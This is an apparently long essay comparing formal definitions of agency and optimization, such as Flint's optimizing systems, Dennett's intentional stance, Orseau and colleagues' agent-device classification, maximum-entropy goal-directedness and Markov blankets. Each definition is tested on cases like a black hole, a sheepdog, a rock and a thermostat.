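A sheepdog, used as a positive control, also scores 99.7 bits when it gathers ten sheep from a field with 1,000 places into a single pen. Any cut-off that includes the sheepdog's herding therefore includes the black hole too. A dog that walks back to its water bowl from any of 1,024 places in a garden scores only 10 bits, the same as the ball in the valley.

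The score depends heavily on how many things move, which has little to do with agency. A hundred grains of sand that each slide from any of 1,000 positions to the bottom of a pit would score almost 1,000 bits. A capable agent can also score nothing. One of Flint's readers described an advanced AI whose only goal is to keep a chess set in a certain position, and which drops this goal once anybody disturbs the pieces. If the tester considers only the pieces, the basin and the target set are identical, so the AI scores 0 bits, like the rock. The tester can correct this by including the people who try to reach the board, since they start in many places and all end up away from it. But the tester has to know what the AI is doing to choose those variables.

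### The galaxy and the rock in a box

Soon after the essay appeared, a reader asked whether adding a big black hole to the middle of a galaxy would turn the galaxy into a system that optimizes for a really big black hole, and credited the example to Ramana Kumar. Flint answered that it would, and that a large planet near some smaller ones would also count as an optimizing system if the smaller ones eventually ended up in it. Flint compared the black hole to a ball rolling down a hill, since a black hole doesn't seem alive and doesn't respond in any meaningful way to obstacles. Flint said the definition was therefore not yet a very good definition of agency.

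This concession was too quick, since a black hole doesn't pull in most of its galaxy. The example works better with gas in a dense disk close to the hole. Flint's conclusion still holds, because a definition of agency that includes a disk of gas around a black hole is no better than one that includes a galaxy.

Another participant found it less strange to call a black hole an agent. They still thought it odd, but could see life, black holes and AI systems as forces that compete to shape the future. This view is close to the 2024 commenter's suggestion that black holes are a special kind of agent, though the participant gave no reason to think that a black hole competes the way an animal does.

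The reader who asked about the galaxy also raised a false negative. A person who wants to travel as fast as possible has no target set, because at any speed they would prefer to go faster. A ranking of states, like Yudkowsky's, would handle this. Flint worried that every system would then count as an optimizer, because someone can always find a ranking that the system moves up. The reader disagreed, and described a rock in a box in an otherwise empty universe. Nothing happens, even after someone moves the rock out of the box. No ranking makes this look like optimization, except one that rates every state as equally good.

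Flint accepted this, and noted that rating all states equally is like including all of them in the target set, so the degree of optimization should be zero. This matches the score of 0 bits for the rock on the beach. Flint then raised a harder problem, which is that if a ranking puts states of higher entropy first, every closed physical system moves up the ranking under the second law of thermodynamics. Such a ranking would be nearly flat, because almost all possible states have close to the maximum entropy, and Flint thought a good measure should give it a very low score. Flint did not have such a measure and asked whether the reader knew of one. The reader preferred to define optimization by the computation inside a system.

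### Robustness, duality and retargetability

Besides classifying a system as optimizing or not, the essay offers three ways to describe an optimizing system, all of which help distinguish the black hole from the sheepdog. *Robustness* is how many ways the system can be disturbed without stopping it, and how large a disturbance it can take. *Duality* is the extent to which the system divides into a part that optimizes and a part that it works on. *Retargetability* is whether a microscopic change can give the system a new target that it reaches just as well.

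The 100 bits for the black hole came from counting positions and ignoring motion. A small particle released at rest, at the Earth's distance from a hole of one solar mass, falls straight in. To be captured, a particle falling from that distance must have less angular momentum per unit of mass than 4GM/c, which means a sideways speed below about 12 metres per second. A slightly faster particle misses and, in empty space, keeps orbiting the hole. If particles at that distance had no inward or outward motion, and sideways velocities spread evenly over all directions up to the Earth's orbital speed of 30 kilometres per second, the hole would capture about one in six million of them. Sideways motion is a much smaller problem for a sheepdog, because it can chase a sheep that runs off.

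Yet the hole itself is very robust. Throwing a star at it only makes it bigger, whereas a thorn in the paw can stop the dog. Flint's notion of robustness covers disturbances both to the things being moved and to the thing that moves them, but he gives no rule for weighing one kind against the other. A tester who mostly disturbs the things being moved will rank the dog far above the hole, and the ranking reverses if the tester mostly disturbs the mover. Tests for agency should probably give more weight to disturbances to the moved things, because even a rock can withstand disturbances to itself.

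Duality is a less useful test. A robot that moves a vase has high duality because it is clearly separate from the vase. The division between a heavy black hole and a few light bodies is fairly clear at first, but each captured body becomes part of the hole and adds to its pull. Objects of similar mass that fall towards one another have no such division. However, a definition should not require every agent to have high duality. One reader pointed out that a well-built AI might survive the loss of a server or some corrupted data, and so would lack the fragile core that Flint associates with high duality. Flint agreed that duality is not a good sign of whether a system contains something like an AI.

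Retargetability separates the cases most clearly. Changing a few bits in a robot's memory can make the robot move the vase to a different place, and Flint thinks such changes may point towards something like an agent. A sheepdog changes direction at a whistle, and a thermostat accepts a new temperature when someone turns the dial, though these changes are small rather than microscopic. No small change makes a ball roll to a different low point or makes matter fall towards somewhere other than the black hole. A tree is in between, because changing the shape of its leaves would require changing the genes in all its cells.

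| Illustrative case | Score | When something gets in the way | When the working part is damaged | Small change sets a new target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock on a flat beach | 0 bits | it has no target to miss | it has no working part | no |
| Ball in a valley | 10 bits | a wall stops it | it has no separate working part | no |
| Thermostat, heater and room | 5 bits | it makes up for an open window, within limits | a cut wire stops it | yes, at the dial |
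| Sheepdog and ten sheep | about 100 bits | the dog goes round | an injury stops it | yes, by a whistle |
| Black hole and ten bodies at rest | about 100 bits | a sideways push makes a body miss | almost nothing damages it | no |

If a definition required retargetability as well as a high score, it would exclude the black hole and keep the sheepdog. But it would also admit some toys. In one kind of marble run, marbles dropped anywhere at the top roll into the left or right cup, depending on a flap that a breath of air can tip. It is reliable and very easy to retarget, but nobody thinks it is an agent. The requirement might also exclude some animals. A garden spider builds one kind of web by instinct, and getting it to build another would probably be about as hard as changing the shape of a tree's leaves.

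### How the variables change the score

A critic at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory thought that Flint had excluded the bottle cap only by choosing a small basin. The critic imagined a bottle in a sealed room, with a cap that lets water molecules in but not out. Every water molecule in the room would eventually hit the cap, pass into the bottle and stay there. If the tester allows only starting states with all the water in the bottle, the basin equals the target set and the score is 0. With the same cap, if the water can start anywhere in a 30,000-litre room and the bottle holds one litre, the score is nearly 15 bits per molecule.

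No passive cap could let single molecules through in only one direction, because that would break the second law of thermodynamics. But a bottle of drying agent in a sealed room would do something similar, so the objection doesn't depend on an impossible device. Most of the objection can be answered by requiring the basin to include every starting state that leads to the target, as the usual mathematics of attractors does. The tester then can't leave out the rest of the room, so the one-way cap counts as an optimizing system and the ordinary cap doesn't. Flint accepted a similar verdict on a container built to evaporate water and condense it in the middle, but added that there was nothing like agency in it.

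The choice of variables is harder to settle. Another reader observed that anybody can add imaginary variables to a description, with a rule that sets them all to zero at every step. Adding 20 such bits to the description of the rock on the beach gives a basin of 1,000 × 2²⁰ members, while the target set still has 1,000, so the rock scores 20 bits. It now scores higher than both the thermostat and the ball, although the rock itself hasn't changed. The reader also gave a less artificial example, a computer program that only sets a variable to zero. The program scores 64 bits if the variable is 64 bits long, and more if the variable is longer.

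Real rocks have variables that behave much like the dummy bits. One participant asked about a metal bar, where any uneven pattern of heat fades until the whole bar is the same temperature. The same happens in a rock in the shade. If we treat the rock as 20 pieces, each of which starts either warm or cool, there are 2²⁰ starting patterns. They all fade into the same final pattern, so the rock gets 20 bits without any imaginary variables.

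Requiring the simplest adequate description seems natural. This removes the dummy bits, but whether it removes the heat in the rock depends on what the description is meant to do. The reader who proposed the dummy variables also doubted that observers with different ideas of simplicity would agree on the scores. In the theory of Kolmogorov complexity, which measures data by the length of the shortest program that produces it, changing the programming language changes the result by no more than a fixed amount. Nobody in the discussion had a similar guarantee for optimization, and the reader suspected there might not be one.

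Continuous variables cause further trouble. *Motivations for the Definition of an Optimisation Space* points out that "smaller" isn't a very sensible notion when there are infinitely many states. A square-root program can start from any positive number and finish in a narrow range around the answer, but that range contains as many numbers as the whole set of positive numbers. Measuring lengths instead of counting doesn't help, because the positive numbers have infinite length and every such program would get an infinite score. Rounding makes the score finite, but the score then depends on how precisely the numbers are stored. A program that stores its estimate in 32 bits can score at most 32 for that variable, and an otherwise identical program that uses 64 bits can score twice as much.

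### Counting microstates

The obvious way to stop people from choosing which variables to use is to include all of them. A *microstate* is one of the internal arrangements that entropy measures, with every particle specified. The black hole gets a very different score when its states are counted as microstates.

The entropy of a non-spinning black hole, in natural units, is 4πGM²/(ħc), where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. The Sun is too light to collapse into a black hole, but if it did, its number of microstates would rise from about e^(10⁵⁸) to about e^(1.05 × 10⁷⁷). The difference is larger for heavier stars, because a black hole's entropy grows with the square of its mass. A basin includes the target states themselves, since a system that starts in them stays in them for as long as the test runs. The states before the collapse are a negligible share of this basin, so the black hole's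 score drops from 100 bits to the same level as the rock's, which is zero to any precision that anyone could write down. If the basin contained only the states before the collapse, the score for the Sun would be about −1.5 × 10⁷⁷ bits.

Flint applies the microscopic argument to the universe as a whole and concludes that it isn't an optimizing system, or is at most an extremely weak one. The universe looks like an optimizing system because it moves towards maximum entropy, but the vast majority of its possible states already have nearly maximum entropy, so the target set contains almost the entire basin. Flint could have used the same reasoning to exclude the black hole in Kumar's example.

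Flint's description of the most common state of the universe as a nearly uniform gas leaves out gravity. When gravity matters, clumping can raise the entropy, and a black hole has the most entropy that can fit into a region of its size. A star that collapses into one is therefore more like a gas spreading through a room than like sheep entering a pen. The Johns Hopkins critic disagreed with Flint's verdict on the universe and thought that a system that gets nearly everything into its target should count as a strong optimizer. But without a comparison of sizes, a bottle cap would count as a perfect optimizer, since it keeps all the water where it already was.

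Counting microstates seems to give the right answer for the black hole, but it also gives the sheepdog a score of zero. Penning the sheep reduces the uncertainty about their positions by 99.7 bits, but the dog gives off heat as it runs, and each joule of heat adds about 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits of entropy to the air. Once the air is included, the final states far outnumber the initial ones. Every closed system scores zero for the same reason, because its entropy doesn't fall. A definition based on microstates would therefore exclude every person and dog, along with the black hole, the rock and the thermostat.

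Flint's examples switch between the two ways of counting. Flint describes the ball by only its position and speed, but describes the tree as an arrangement of atoms in a sealed block of soil and air. Flint calls the set of fully grown trees tiny compared with all the ways to arrange those atoms, but the definition requires a comparison with the basin, which contains only the arrangements that already include a living seed or tree. One reader made this objection using a mushroom in a closed container, where the grown mushroom and its waste heat have more possible arrangements than the spore and its food had. The tree therefore meets the definition when the tester looks at its height and branches, but not when the tester counts every atom in a sealed system.

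Counting the positions of the sheep while ignoring the heat in the air needs a justification, as Yudkowsky recognized in 2008. Suppose a switch determines whether the world survives, and nobody knows which way it is set. Forcing it to the safe setting removes one bit of uncertainty, and by the second law of thermodynamics that bit of entropy must go somewhere else, perhaps into a photon that flies off into space. Setting the switch is worthwhile because people care about the switch and not the photon. If they cared equally about every detail of the universe, no action could count as an improvement.

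A tester can choose the variables for the sheepdog by looking at what the dog responds to, rather than relying on an observer's preferences. The dog watches the sheep, changes course when one breaks away and ignores the motion of air molecules. A black hole offers no similar basis for choosing variables, because it has no sensor and responds to the mass of whatever comes near as any other heavy object would. To use this difference, a tester would have to look at how the dog responds to the sheep, since the counts of starting and final states don't contain that information.

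## Definitions based on what best predicts a system

Anyone who assumes that a sheepdog wants the sheep in the pen can predict much of what the dog will do, including how it will respond when a sheep breaks away. For a ball rolling down a hill, gravity and friction give better predictions than any assumption about what the ball wants. Some theorists use this difference to define agency, counting a system as an agent if attributing goals to it is the best way to predict its behaviour.

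### Dennett's intentional stance

Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, described three ways to predict what a system will do. Someone taking the *physical stance* works from the system's physical make-up and the laws of nature. Someone taking the *design stance* assumes the system will work as designed, which is how people predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing what is inside it. Someone taking the *intentional stance* treats the system as a rational agent. They work out what it ought to believe in its situation and what it ought to want, then predict that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants.

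Dennett held that any system whose behaviour this method predicts "reliably and voluminously" is a believer in the full sense. He was writing about belief, but later writers apply the same criterion to agency. The method works on people, most animals and chess computers, and even a little on lightning. An electrician told Dennett that he had worked out how to protect a water pump by reasoning that lightning always wants the best way to the ground but sometimes falls for a second-best one.

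Dennett saw that the intentional stance might work on everything. A lectern in a lecture room behaves exactly like a rational agent that believes it is at the centre of the civilized world and wants to stay there. He answered that describing the lectern this way adds no predictive power, because everyone already knew it would stay put and chose its beliefs and desires to fit. With a person or a dog, the intentional stance gives predictions that nobody could get in practice by any other method.

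A falling stone fails to qualify as an agent for a slightly different reason. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) takes the example from a later essay by Dennett. Saying that the stone "wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain why it follows a parabola rather than some other path. Newton's laws already predict the whole path, so assuming a goal adds nothing to the prediction.

The thermostat is a harder case. Dennett was willing to grant it about half a dozen beliefs, such as that the room is too cold or that the boiler is on, but called it an extremely degenerate case. The same mechanism could control the water in a tank or the speed of a train, so its states are hardly about heat. He then imagined adding an eye that recognises shivering people, some knowledge of geography and the ability to shop for fuel. Each addition reduces the number of other jobs the device could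 do and makes it more plausible that it has beliefs about the temperature of this particular room.

In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett suggests a stricter requirement, the "unity condition". He considers an animal that seeks food in many different ways, each triggered by different sensory inputs. A physiologist would probably find nothing that these behaviours share with one another but not with the animal's other behaviour, so the goal of getting food unifies them in a way that physiology doesn't. Dennett's improved thermostat might meet this condition, but an ordinary thermostat would probably fail it, because one sensor and one switch already account for everything it does.

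### A goal for every behaviour

The problem with the lectern also arises if we define an agent as anything that behaves as if it were maximizing some utility function, which assigns a number to each possible outcome. Economists and AI researchers often describe a rational agent as one that maximizes expected utility, and certain theorems show that anyone whose preferences are consistent in specific ways can be described like this.

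The AI researcher Rohin Shah pointed out that this includes everything. For any system, let h be the history so far and a the next action, and define

U(h, a) = 1 if a is what the system in fact does after h, and 0 otherwise.

A utility function can be chosen so that a system's actual behaviour gets the highest possible utility at every step. A rock maximizes a function that gives 1 for staying put, and a black hole maximizes one that rewards obeying general relativity. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* gives the example of a creature that twitches on the ground, which perfectly maximizes the utility of twitching in exactly that way.

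*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, a reply to Shah, accepts that Shah's argument is technically sound but argues that it misses an important connection between consistent preferences and goal-directed behaviour. Shah's argument still refutes the simple definition. A definition that uses utility functions has to restrict them, either by penalizing ones with long descriptions or by limiting what they can refer to.

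### Agents and devices

Orseau and colleagues chose to penalize length. They compare two ways to describe the same behaviour. A *device* description is a rule that gives the next output, or the probability of each possible output, from what has happened so far. An *agent* description gives a goal and an environment, and leaves the observer to work out which actions would serve the goal. The calculation has four steps:

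1. List the possible device descriptions and give each a prior weight, which is its probability before anyone looks at the behaviour. In the most general version, a description that is ℓ bits long gets a weight of 2^(−ℓ), so each extra bit halves it.
2. Do the same for agent descriptions. Real agents make mistakes, so each description also allows for a certain rate of actions that don't serve the goal.
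3. Work out how probable each description makes the observed behaviour. The weighted average over all devices is M_d, and the weighted average over all agents is M_g.
4. Give the two classes equal prior probability and apply Bayes' rule:

P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_d + M_g).

Suppose the shortest device description that perfectly predicts a stone takes 20 bits, and the shortest agent description takes 35 because it has to account for the parabola as well as the goal. These lengths are invented, and the example ignores all longer descriptions. The odds that the stone is an agent are 2^(−35) to 2^(−20), or 1 to 32,768. For a thermostat, the device description "if it's colder than the setting, start heating" is about as long as the agent description "keep the temperature close to the setting". If both take 20 bits, the probability that the thermostat is an agent is 0.5. This matches Dennett's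 later remark that a thermostat is the simplest artifact to which anyone can apply the intentional stance.

The network that chooses moves in AlphaGo, a program that plays Go, is at the other extreme. It can play well by reacting to the current position, without searching ahead. Describing it as a device takes a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, but describing it as an agent takes only the goal of winning at Go. A system can therefore be an agent by this definition even if it works entirely by reflex.

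### The experiments

Orseau and colleagues tested the method on a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A triangle moves up, down, left or right, and the experimenter can steer it along any path. Each device description is a rule that predicts the next move using only the triangle's last move and what is in the cell in front of it. With 4 possible last moves and 6 kinds of cell, a rule has to cover 24 situations, so there are 4²⁴ (about 3 × 10¹⁴) deterministic rules. The agent descriptions have only four goals, one for each balloon.

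The table gives each description a score, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it assigns to the path. A lower score means a better prediction, and a difference of 1 multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

| Path | Cost as a device | Cost as an agent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| In circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | device, about 300 million to 1 |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | agent, about 900 to 1 |
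| To the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 | agent, about 100,000 to 1 |
| Along the walls | 20.1 | 45.6 | device, at least 30 million to 1 |
| Towards one balloon, then another | 64.5 | 30.3 | agent, about 7 × 10¹⁴ to 1 |
| At random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | device, about 12 to 1 |

The odds for the path along the walls are a lower limit because the published figures for that path are inconsistent. The costs imply a difference of about 25, but the paper gives 17.

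The inefficient trip to the blue balloon is stronger evidence of agency than the efficient trip to the magenta one, because the blue balloon is hard to reach and a simple reactive rule would rarely get there. The random path scores badly under both descriptions. Giving each move a probability of one in four would score 138.6, which is better than either description. The method still gives a 92% probability that the path came from a device, because it allows only two classes and can't reject both.

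The classification of the path that changes direction depends heavily on what each class contains. Its agent score of 30.3 (lower is better) assumes that agents can switch goals. If each agent has to keep one goal throughout, the score rises to 92.1, and the path is classified as a device at odds of about a trillion to one.

The experiments did not include a rock, but the formulas can be applied to a similar case, a triangle that pushes against the same wall for 25 steps and never moves, while exactly one other move would take it closer to each balloon. It scores 8.1 as a device and 30.7 as an agent, where lower is better, so the odds are about 7 billion to one that it is a device. The method also correctly classifies the positive control, a triangle that reaches the magenta balloon, as an agent. But an experimenter can draw these paths by hand, so the experiments test whether the scores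 look sensible, not whether they detect real agents. Orseau and colleagues suggest comparing the scores with human judgements, which they had not done.

### Dependence on the description language

The length of a description depends on the language it is written in. In a language with a short word for "tries to reach the ground", the stone's agent description might shrink from 35 bits to 20, and the stone would then have the same odds as the thermostat.

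Orseau and colleagues point out that with a general enough set of descriptions, the influence of the prior on predictions soon fades. The prior can still influence the verdict between agent and device, however much evidence there is, because each class can imitate the other if it is general enough. A device description can imitate any agent by including an all-purpose planning program and stating the agent's goal. If the planning program is 100 bits long, the odds in favour of agency can never go much above 2¹⁰⁰ to 1. An agent description can imitate any predictable device by giving the device's rule and adding that the agent wants to follow it. If that addition takes 15 bits, the odds that a stone is an agent can't fall much below 1 to 32,768, even after a million years of watching it. Both limits depend on the language used to write the descriptions.

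Orseau and colleagues recognise the first limit and suggest a prior that also penalises computing time, which makes device descriptions with hidden planning less probable. This creates the opposite problem, because the prior doesn't penalise the planning in agent descriptions, so everything may start to look like an agent. They propose to compensate, for example by doubling the penalty for the length of the goal. Suppose a thermostat's device and agent descriptions are each 20 bits long and its rule takes almost no time to compute. Doubling the penalty then changes the odds that the thermostat is an agent from even to about one in a million, so the classification depends on a technical choice with no obvious connection to thermostats.

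The experiments avoid the problem by keeping both classes small. A rule that uses information from only one cell ahead can't imitate a planner, and an agent whose goal must be one of four balloons can't have running in circles as its goal. This makes the verdicts clear, but only relative to those classes. The objection is most serious for rocks and thermostats, whose descriptions are so short that a few bits make a large difference.

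### Consistency instead of prediction

Some later work drops the comparison between stances. In *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, Biehl and Virgo (2022) ask only whether a system's physical dynamics are consistent with its having beliefs and a goal. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a decision problem in which some of the facts are hidden from the decision-maker. Given a system and a POMDP, a tester checks whether the system's internal states can stand for beliefs about the hidden facts and whether its actions are the best ones given those beliefs.

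Consistency is easy to achieve. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2024) considers only a system's outward behaviour and pairs it with an imagined environment and a signal that marks success. The system counts as rational for that environment if no other behaviour would have a higher chance of succeeding at least once. The environment represents what the system "believes" and the signal represents what it "wants", and neither has to match the real world.

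McGregor and colleagues show that every system has at least one such interpretation, though it may be trivial. For example, if success is impossible whatever the system does, all behaviour is equally good. A stricter test would require an environment for which the system's behaviour is the only best one. They show that the systems that pass this test are exactly the deterministic ones, whose outputs involve no chance. The proofs are in a companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025). They construct an environment in which any departure from the system's actual behaviour permanently removes its chance of success, which resembles Shah's utility function.

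As a definition of agency, this stricter demand would wrongly include a rock that always stays put and exclude a person who tosses a coin to choose between two equally good restaurants. The person would fail because going straight to either restaurant would be just as good. Systems with limited memory are an exception, because a random choice can serve them better than any fixed one. Suppose a driver has to turn off at the second of two identical junctions and can't remember whether they have passed the first. Always turning and never turning both fail, but turning with probability one half at each junction succeeds a quarter of the time, which is the best possible result.

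Requiring a system's supposed beliefs to change sensibly as evidence comes in doesn't exclude the rock either. McGregor and colleagues show that a system that is rational for one imagined environment remains rational for an updated version of it after each step. The update follows Bayes' rule, with the added assumption that the system hasn't yet succeeded. This assumption makes sense because only the first success counts, so a choice matters only if success is still to come. An observer can therefore keep updating a rock's "beliefs" indefinitely while nothing happens inside the rock.

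McGregor and colleagues present this as a challenge to methods like that of Orseau and colleagues, since no behaviour is unique to agents. A Bayesian comparison can still work, because it needs only one of the two descriptions to be simpler than the other, and the rock's trivial goal is still a clumsy way to say that it stays put. McGregor and colleagues accept that the trivial attributions are unlikely to be useful and that their framework has no way to rank one attribution above another. They also think a theory of agency should cover thermostats, if only to explain in what sense a thermostat behaves as if it were an agent.

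### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn Dennett's idea into a score. They ask how much better an observer can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a given goal than by guessing at random. For a choice between n options, the score is

max over β of the average of [ln p_β(choice) − ln(1/n)],

where p_β(choice) is proportional to e^(β × utility). The number β represents how competently the system pursues the goal. At β = 0 the prediction is a random guess, and as β grows the prediction gets closer to perfect pursuit. The name "maximum entropy" refers to the fact that, for each level of success, the predicted behaviour is as random as it can be. The observer therefore assumes nothing about the system beyond the goal and how well it does.

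The main example is a mouse that can go left or right, with cheese on one side. The utility is 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best prediction has β = ln 2, and the score is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 − ln 0.5, or about 0.19. A mouse that always gets the cheese scores ln 2, or about 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options. A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69, because consistent avoidance counts as equally strong evidence that the result is no accident.

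MacDermott and colleagues prove that a system scores zero for any goal it can't affect. They deal with Shah's problem by letting the tester choose which variables utility depends on and leave out the system's own actions. If utility could depend on those actions, every deterministic system would get the maximum score for the goal of doing what it does.

The experiments used a grid of 4 by 10 squares with a cliff along the top edge and a wind that sometimes blows the system towards it. The score fell towards zero as the system's moves became more random. It also fell when the experimenters enlarged the goal area from one square to as many as four, even though the system still behaved perfectly, because reaching a goal is weaker evidence that a system is trying to when many kinds of behaviour would reach it. However, the score stayed high when the program could search for the utility function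 that fitted best. The system always headed for the nearest goal squares, so its behaviour fitted a utility function that favoured those squares in particular.

Whether a rock scores zero depends on the options the tester gives it. If staying put is the only option, n is 1 and the rock scores zero for every goal. If the tester's model also includes rolling away, and utility depends on where the rock ends up, the rock scores 0.69, the same as the perfect mouse. Similarly, a black hole scores zero if its only option is to pull matter in, but gets the maximum score if the model also includes pushing matter away. The measure therefore needs a separate account of what a system could have done.

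The thermostat needs no such trick, because it can turn the heating on or off. If the room is cold half the time and too warm the other half, a thermostat that always chooses correctly scores about 0.69 for each choice and about 693 for a thousand. The largest possible score grows with the number of decisions, so any cut-off that includes the mouse's single choice also includes the thermostat. This is less strange given that MacDermott and colleagues interpret the score as an amount of evidence for goal-directedness. A thousand correct choices are better evidence than one, even if they show only a very simple goal.

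*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) criticises the measure using two variants of the mouse example. In "The Cheese-Craving Stone", a stone that can't move replaces the mouse. In "The Black Hole Collector", a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes. Random behaviour is as good as optimal behaviour in both cases, so Rajcic and Søgaard worry that the measure can't tell goal-directed systems from others. They accept that the zero-score theorem may exclude the stone, but think the black hole case depends on what the tester counts as affecting the utility.

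The definition already settles the second case if every route has the same utility. The best prediction is then a random guess for any β, so every mouse scores zero. This includes a mouse that badly wants to reach the black hole, which is a false negative. MacDermott and colleagues accept such false negatives because a lack of evidence for a goal doesn't show that there is no goal.

### Whether the answer depends on the observer

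Rajcic and Søgaard raise the broader objection that such measures describe how well a model fits a system and can't reveal an objective property of the system itself. For example, a mouse that runs to the cheese may want that piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and its behaviour in one maze fits all three.

Dennett had discussed a more extreme version of this worry, which he credited to the philosopher Robert Nozick. Martians who could calculate the motion of every particle would never need the intentional stance to predict people. If agency depends on which stance predicts best, people would be agents for one another but not for the Martians. Similarly, a thermostat might be an agent for its owner but not for the engineer who built it.

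Dennett replied that observers are free to choose a stance, but how well a stance works is an objective fact. A Martian could predict the exact finger movements of a stockbroker who phones in an order for 500 shares. But countless other movements, by other people, would have placed the same order and had the same effect on the market. A Martian who didn't know this would have missed a real pattern that can be described only in terms of beliefs and desires.

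This reply works well for people. It also gives a reason to treat a black hole differently. Countless kinds of falling matter produce the same black hole, but physicists can describe that pattern briefly without mentioning goals. The thermostat is still a borderline case, because an engineer can describe its pattern in terms of a sensor and a switch almost as briefly as in terms of a goal.

Orseau and colleagues accept that their probability is subjective and suggest that the prior could reflect an observer's knowledge and computing power. This makes the method more realistic, but whether something counts as an agent then depends on what observers know. Before Newton, many scholars followed Aristotle in thinking that stones fall because they seek their natural place. For them, a goal may have predicted a stone's motion as well as anything else. It would be odd to say that stones were agents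 until the seventeenth century, so the definition works better if it refers to the best description anyone could use, not the best one currently known. It must still limit computing power, because with unlimited power, like the Martians', physics would always give the best predictions and nothing would count as an agent.

### Two meanings of compression

The 2024 comment that proposed the black hole test mentioned definitions that equate agency with compression, but did not specify which ones. "Compression" has at least two meanings in this literature, and a black hole counts as an agent under one but not the other.

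In the method of Orseau and colleagues, an observer compresses the description of a system's behaviour. The system is an agent if citing its goals gives a shorter description than listing its responses. A black hole fails this test. An observer who assumes that it wants to swallow as much as possible would wrongly expect it to pull in bodies that stay in orbit. The observer can add that the hole acts only through gravity, but then all the predictions come from the law of gravity, and the goal only makes the description longer.

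In the other meaning, the system itself makes the world easier to compress. The most efficient code uses about log₂(1/p) bits for a state with probability p. *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* (johnswentworth, 2021) builds on this fact to define optimizing as changing the world so that its state takes fewer bits in some fixed code.

Suppose a builder gives a utility of 2 to a finished house, 1 to a half-built one, and 0 to both a pile of timber and a ruin. A probability for each state x follows from the formula

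P(x) = 2^u(x) / Z,

where u(x) is the utility of x, and Z is the sum of 2^u over all the states, here 4 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 8. The finished house gets a probability of 1/2 and a code of 1 bit. The half-built house gets 1/4 and 2 bits, and the pile and the ruin each get 1/8 and 3 bits. Building the house from the pile therefore raises the utility by 2 and shortens the description by 2 bits. The same conversion works for any utility function over a finite number of states, so maximizing expected utility is equivalent to minimizing the average length of the code.

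The average length also divides into two parts:

average bits = H(P₁) + D(P₁ ‖ P₂).

P₁ is the actual probability of each state, and P₂ is the probability built into the code. H, the entropy of P₁, measures how unpredictable the world is, and D measures how far P₁ is from P₂. An optimizer can therefore make the world more predictable or make it look more like the world the code was designed for.

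The account doesn't require a separate part that does the optimizing, so a black hole seems to pass. The description of a star is long because it has to cover the star's composition and internal currents. After the star collapses and settles down, an outside observer needs, besides its position, motion and orientation, only its mass, charge and spin, which take 96 bits at 32 bits each. This result again depends on leaving out the internal states.

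But this test is easy to pass. A rusting nail counts as an optimizer if the code gives rust a short description, and so does a ball rolling to a stop in a valley if the code gives low-energy states short descriptions. A rock that never moves passes only if the code gives every position a description of the same length. Every code corresponds to a utility function, so if any code is allowed, Shah's problem returns for any system that changes steadily in one direction. johnswentworth was defining optimization, and offered the account as a possible step towards better foundations for agency. To serve as a definition of agency, it would need something like Yudkowsky's safeguard, which would count the length of the code as part of the description.

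## Definitions based on keeping a boundary

Some theorists start with a system's boundary, such as a bacterium's membrane, and try to derive perception, action and goals from it. They start there because the boundary seems to belong to the system itself, whereas goals and codes come at least partly from whoever describes the system.

### Markov blankets

The mathematical version of a boundary is a *Markov blanket*, a concept that the computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced for networks of variables. It is a set of variables that, once known, makes the inside of a system statistically independent of the outside. If μ stands for the internal states, η for the external states and b for the blanket, then

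p(μ, η | b) = p(μ | b) × p(η | b).

The inside and the outside can be correlated, as long as the correlation disappears once b is known. For example, if a prisoner's only contact with the world is by post, the letters are the blanket. The prisoner's diary might mention an election, which would make the diary and the world correlated. But someone who has read every letter in and out can learn nothing more about the election from the diary.

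Theorists usually divide the blanket into *sensory states*, s, like the incoming letters, and *active states*, a, like the outgoing ones. As *Neural and phenotypic representation under the free-energy principle* (2020) explains, internal states don't affect sensory states, and external states don't affect active states. Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2022), in *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things*, write this as four equations, each with some random noise added:

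dη/dt = f_η(η, s, a)

ds/dt = f_s(η, s, a)

da/dt = f_a(s, a, μ)

dμ/dt = f_μ(s, a, μ)

No equation contains both η and μ, so the inside and the outside can influence each other only through the blanket.

### From a blanket to inference and action

The *free energy principle*, which the neuroscientist Karl Friston first developed to explain the brain, builds a theory of inference on this boundary. Friston (2019), in *A free energy principle for a particular physics*, offered it as a theory of every "thing" that is statistically distinguishable from other things. The 2022 version by Friston and colleagues goes roughly as follows:

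1. A thing has internal states behind a Markov blanket. Its most likely internal history therefore depends only on the history of the blanket.
2. The history of the blanket also determines how probable each external history is.
3. If different blanket histories always produce different internal histories, the internal history corresponds to one set of probabilities for the outside. Friston and colleagues interpret it as a "belief" about the outside.
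4. The most likely internal history minimises a quantity called variational free energy, F = D + surprise. D measures how far the belief is from the correct probabilities, and surprise is minus the logarithm of the probability of the thing's own states.
5. If random fluctuations inside the thing are negligible, its active states minimise F too. The thing then looks as if it acts to bring about the sensory states it expects.

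The fourth step is true by construction, because Friston and colleagues define the belief as the correct probabilities. D is therefore zero at the most likely internal history, and F equals surprise. They say only that a thing *looks as if* it makes inferences, because nobody can observe its internal states directly.

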